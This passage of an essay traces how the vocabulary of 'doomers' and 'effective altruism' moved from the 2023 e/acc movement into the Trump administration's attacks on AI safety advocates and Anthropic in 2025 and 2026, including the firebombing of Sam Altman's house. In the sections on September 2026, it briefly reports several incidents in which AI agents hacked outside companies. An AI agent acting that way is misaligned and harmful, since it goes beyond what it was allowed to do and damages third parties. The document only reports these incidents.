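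*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks thought a few donors linked to effective altruism had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

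The funding is real, and people are entitled to know about it. But it doesn't show what caused the distrust, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides effective altruist spending. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list, replied that AI had "enormous potential" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which were not the donors' main concern. His answer was good in 2025 but is weaker now, because many more people say they fear extinction, though they have also heard warnings from the heads of AI companies.

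The dispute became more serious in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the company of hiding behind "sanctimonious rhetoric" and trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also mocked its "defective altruism" in the statement, which is reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War*. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Common Dreams quotes him calling Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the changeover. Amodei had written that Anthropic would strongly prefer to keep serving the department.

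### Blame for the attack on Altman's house

Krishnan next used the vocabulary in April 2026, after the firebombing of Sam Altman's house. The authorities allege that a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb that set fire to a gate at about 4 a.m. on 10 April (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, Associated Press). They say that within an hour he was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, and that he told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt. They also say he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", which threatened Altman and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example".

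Prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home with attempted murder and arson. His lawyers said he had been having "an acute mental health crisis" and called the incident "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

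Somebody also fired a gun at Altman's house that weekend, but the authorities linked only the first attack to hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). A few days earlier, somebody had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. A note there read "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Local opponents of data centres tend to complain about electricity bills and noise rather than extinction. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported "no clear trend" of AI-related violence.

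In a post two days after the firebombing, Krishnan told "the doomers" to look seriously at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). In another post, quoted by NonZero Newsletter, he called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

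Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* tries to explain how fear of AI could lead to violence. It argues that many people in AI safety are utilitarians, and that if AI threatens to kill everyone, a utilitarian has to weigh any crime that might prevent this against billions of deaths. Petitions are better, but if they fail, violence begins to look justified. Dossier accepts that PauseAI and similar groups condemned the attack and seemed sincere, but says they have never explained what a follower should do if democracy proves too slow.

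Even a strict utilitarian who cared only about preventing extinction would have good reason not to throw a petrol bomb, because violence would not work. Killing a chief executive would not delete a model or stop rival companies from building the next one, and it would make lawmakers less willing to listen to anyone who fears AI. Most people, including many who fear AI, also think murder is wrong whatever it might achieve.

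This refutes Krishnan's "logical outcome" claim, but an unstable person may act on a bad argument. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) makes the milder and more plausible claim that constant talk of apocalypse can sound to such people like "a call to arms". Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it fair to blame the AI safety community. But he agreed that people can misread arguments about such high stakes, and said that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people can easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force.

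Some X users reminded Krishnan that the heads of AI companies issue the same warnings. Altman, for example, signed the extinction statement in 2023. If such statements incite violence, the industry's leaders share the blame, and their statements probably reach more people than PauseAI's do. A poll that Politico published in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That is well over 150 million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. A warning can also be true even if it might provoke a violent reader. People who discover a serious danger should choose their words carefully, but they still have to warn those at risk.

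### The week of 14 September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 7 September began a week of alarm about AI. Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. On their podcast, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

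On Monday 14 September, Trump joined in on Truth Social, his social network. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and called himself "the Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at Sacks's *All-In* conference. Over speakerphone, Trump assured thousands of investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) says in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was putting a complicated debate into the "partisan grammar" he had used for a decade.

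That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On Wednesday an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised, superimposed on the Pentagon. The caption declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats posts like these as a campaign with effective altruists as the enemy.

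The following week a memo by one of Trump's political advisers, who did not work for the White House, was going round the building. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy. Its author claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, and accused it of putting "shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists do worry about the suffering of farmed shrimp.)

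Anthropic's leaders had been denying a connection to effective altruism for some time. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, said of the movement, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has also said he is not a member. But Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, so the denials are more accurate about the Amodeis than about the company's history.

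The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, defended the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), a post on his newsletter. He wrote that charities recommended by one of its evaluators should save more than 340,000 lives. He added that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and that recent hacks by AI agents had proved them right. But he also wrote, "I am not an AI doomer", because he believes AI can go well.

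### Company leaders who want to slow down

In one of his posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). The question is reasonable because Amodei and Altman build some of the world's most advanced AI and were asking everyone to build it more slowly.

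Sacks had already answered that Anthropic wanted regulation because the company would profit from it. But he and Trump can't both be right, since the same rules can't bankrupt Anthropic and also enrich it. The memo's author and Michael gave a third account, in which the safety advocates are true believers in a strange ideology. Sincere believers can profit from their belief, but they can't be running a hoax, because a hoaxer knows the story is false.

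A chief executive could also sincerely want regulation that applies to every company. If each company hurries mainly because its rivals do, a rule that binds all of them would let them all slow down. Any particular proposal could still be unwise, and some companies might still be glad to see smaller rivals struggle to comply with it.

"Decel" now fits these executives fairly well, and "doomer" fits those who think a catastrophe is reasonably likely. The four men had asked for much the same thing, but Trump's allies singled out Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics and focus on safety made him an easy target, and a senior official said he was "a little too weird" for Trump. If the allies had objected only to slowing AI, they would have treated Musk the same way.

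### The two vocabularies compared

The table's left column draws on what e/acc supporters posted, said in interviews and hung on the walls of their party in 2023.

| | E/acc in 2023 | Officials and Trump's advisers, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Decel", "doomer", "safetycel" | "Doomer", "effective altruist", "hoax" |
| Accused group | Effective altruists and AI safety researchers | The same people, with their donors, Anthropic and Democrats |
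| Charge | They hold civilisation back and want to control AI | They invent a danger, capture regulators and would let China win |
| Humour | In-jokes, self-mockery and a pun on "effective altruism" | Insults, boasts and another pun, "defective altruism" |
| Imagery | Space, anime and a neural network with a gun owners' slogan | Trump's raised fist over the Pentagon |

Both groups chose the same opponent, treated it as ridiculous as well as wrong, and made pictures for people to share. Jezos also laughed at himself, but the officials mocked only other people.

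The officials write about America and its race with China, a nationalism that is new; Jezos and bayeslord wrote about civilisation and the universe. E/acc supporters also mostly said that doomers were anxious, misguided or hungry for power. Calling the danger a hoax is a different accusation because it implies deception, while calling someone anxious implies that they believe in the danger.

The officials also had government power. Someone Jezos called a hall monitor might get a hundred rude replies, whereas Trump could take away Anthropic's government business and threaten it with prosecution. A president who offers himself as AI's only guardrail sounds rather like the authoritarians e/acc's founders had spent 2022 warning about, who wanted to be gatekeepers of AI.

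The memo's author even accused effective altruists of putting "possible machine minds over Americans". That charge fits e/acc's founders better, since they are indifferent to whether intelligence stays human. A writer who had learned about AI from e/acc would probably have avoided the subject of machine minds.

### Descent or common cause

The best evidence that official rhetoric descends from e/acc is its choice of target and the people involved. Effective altruism is an unlikely enemy for an American president, and e/acc had chosen its name to mock that movement four years earlier. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (Fortune, 2025), and Andreessen was one of e/acc's most prominent supporters. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to White House officials on AI.

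Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, goes further, arguing that accelerationism holds together the whole alliance between Trump and the technology investors. But Metcalf applies the word to anyone who wants to hasten the collapse of existing institutions, from Nick Land to racist militias. That definition is too broad to show that e/acc in particular had any influence, and Metcalf doesn't trace any official's words to an e/acc post.

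The wording of these statements is weak evidence of e/acc influence. None of the official statements quoted here contains "decel", the word most closely associated with e/acc. Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" resembles Jezos's "hallmonitor complex" and Verdon's "decel mind virus complex", but Americans have used "industrial complex" to criticize things they dislike since Eisenhower.

Industry interests could explain much of the rest. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration feared a slowdown in AI would hurt the stock market as well as help China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One post, which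 its author labelled as an advertisement, named a campaign group connected to Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Influencers could promote such attacks for money without having read Jezos.

Party conflict could explain why the officials chose effective altruists. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and the midterm elections were two months away. The movement was also already notorious because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone to prison for fraud, and the memo specifically mentions him. Contempt for the movement wasn't limited to Republicans, since a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy".

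These explanations overlap, because Andreessen promoted e/acc and also had a large financial interest in AI policy. Without e/acc, investors would still have fought regulation, Hegseth would still have quarrelled with Anthropic over its contract, and Trump would still have used the word "hoax". But officials might have attacked Anthropic simply as left-wing, without mentioning effective altruism, which most voters had never heard of. E/acc probably contributed mainly by helping to teach technology investors to call everyone who feared AI an effective altruist, years before some of those investors went to work for Trump. A good way to test this would be to find out who wrote the Defense Department's posts and what they had been posting in 2023.
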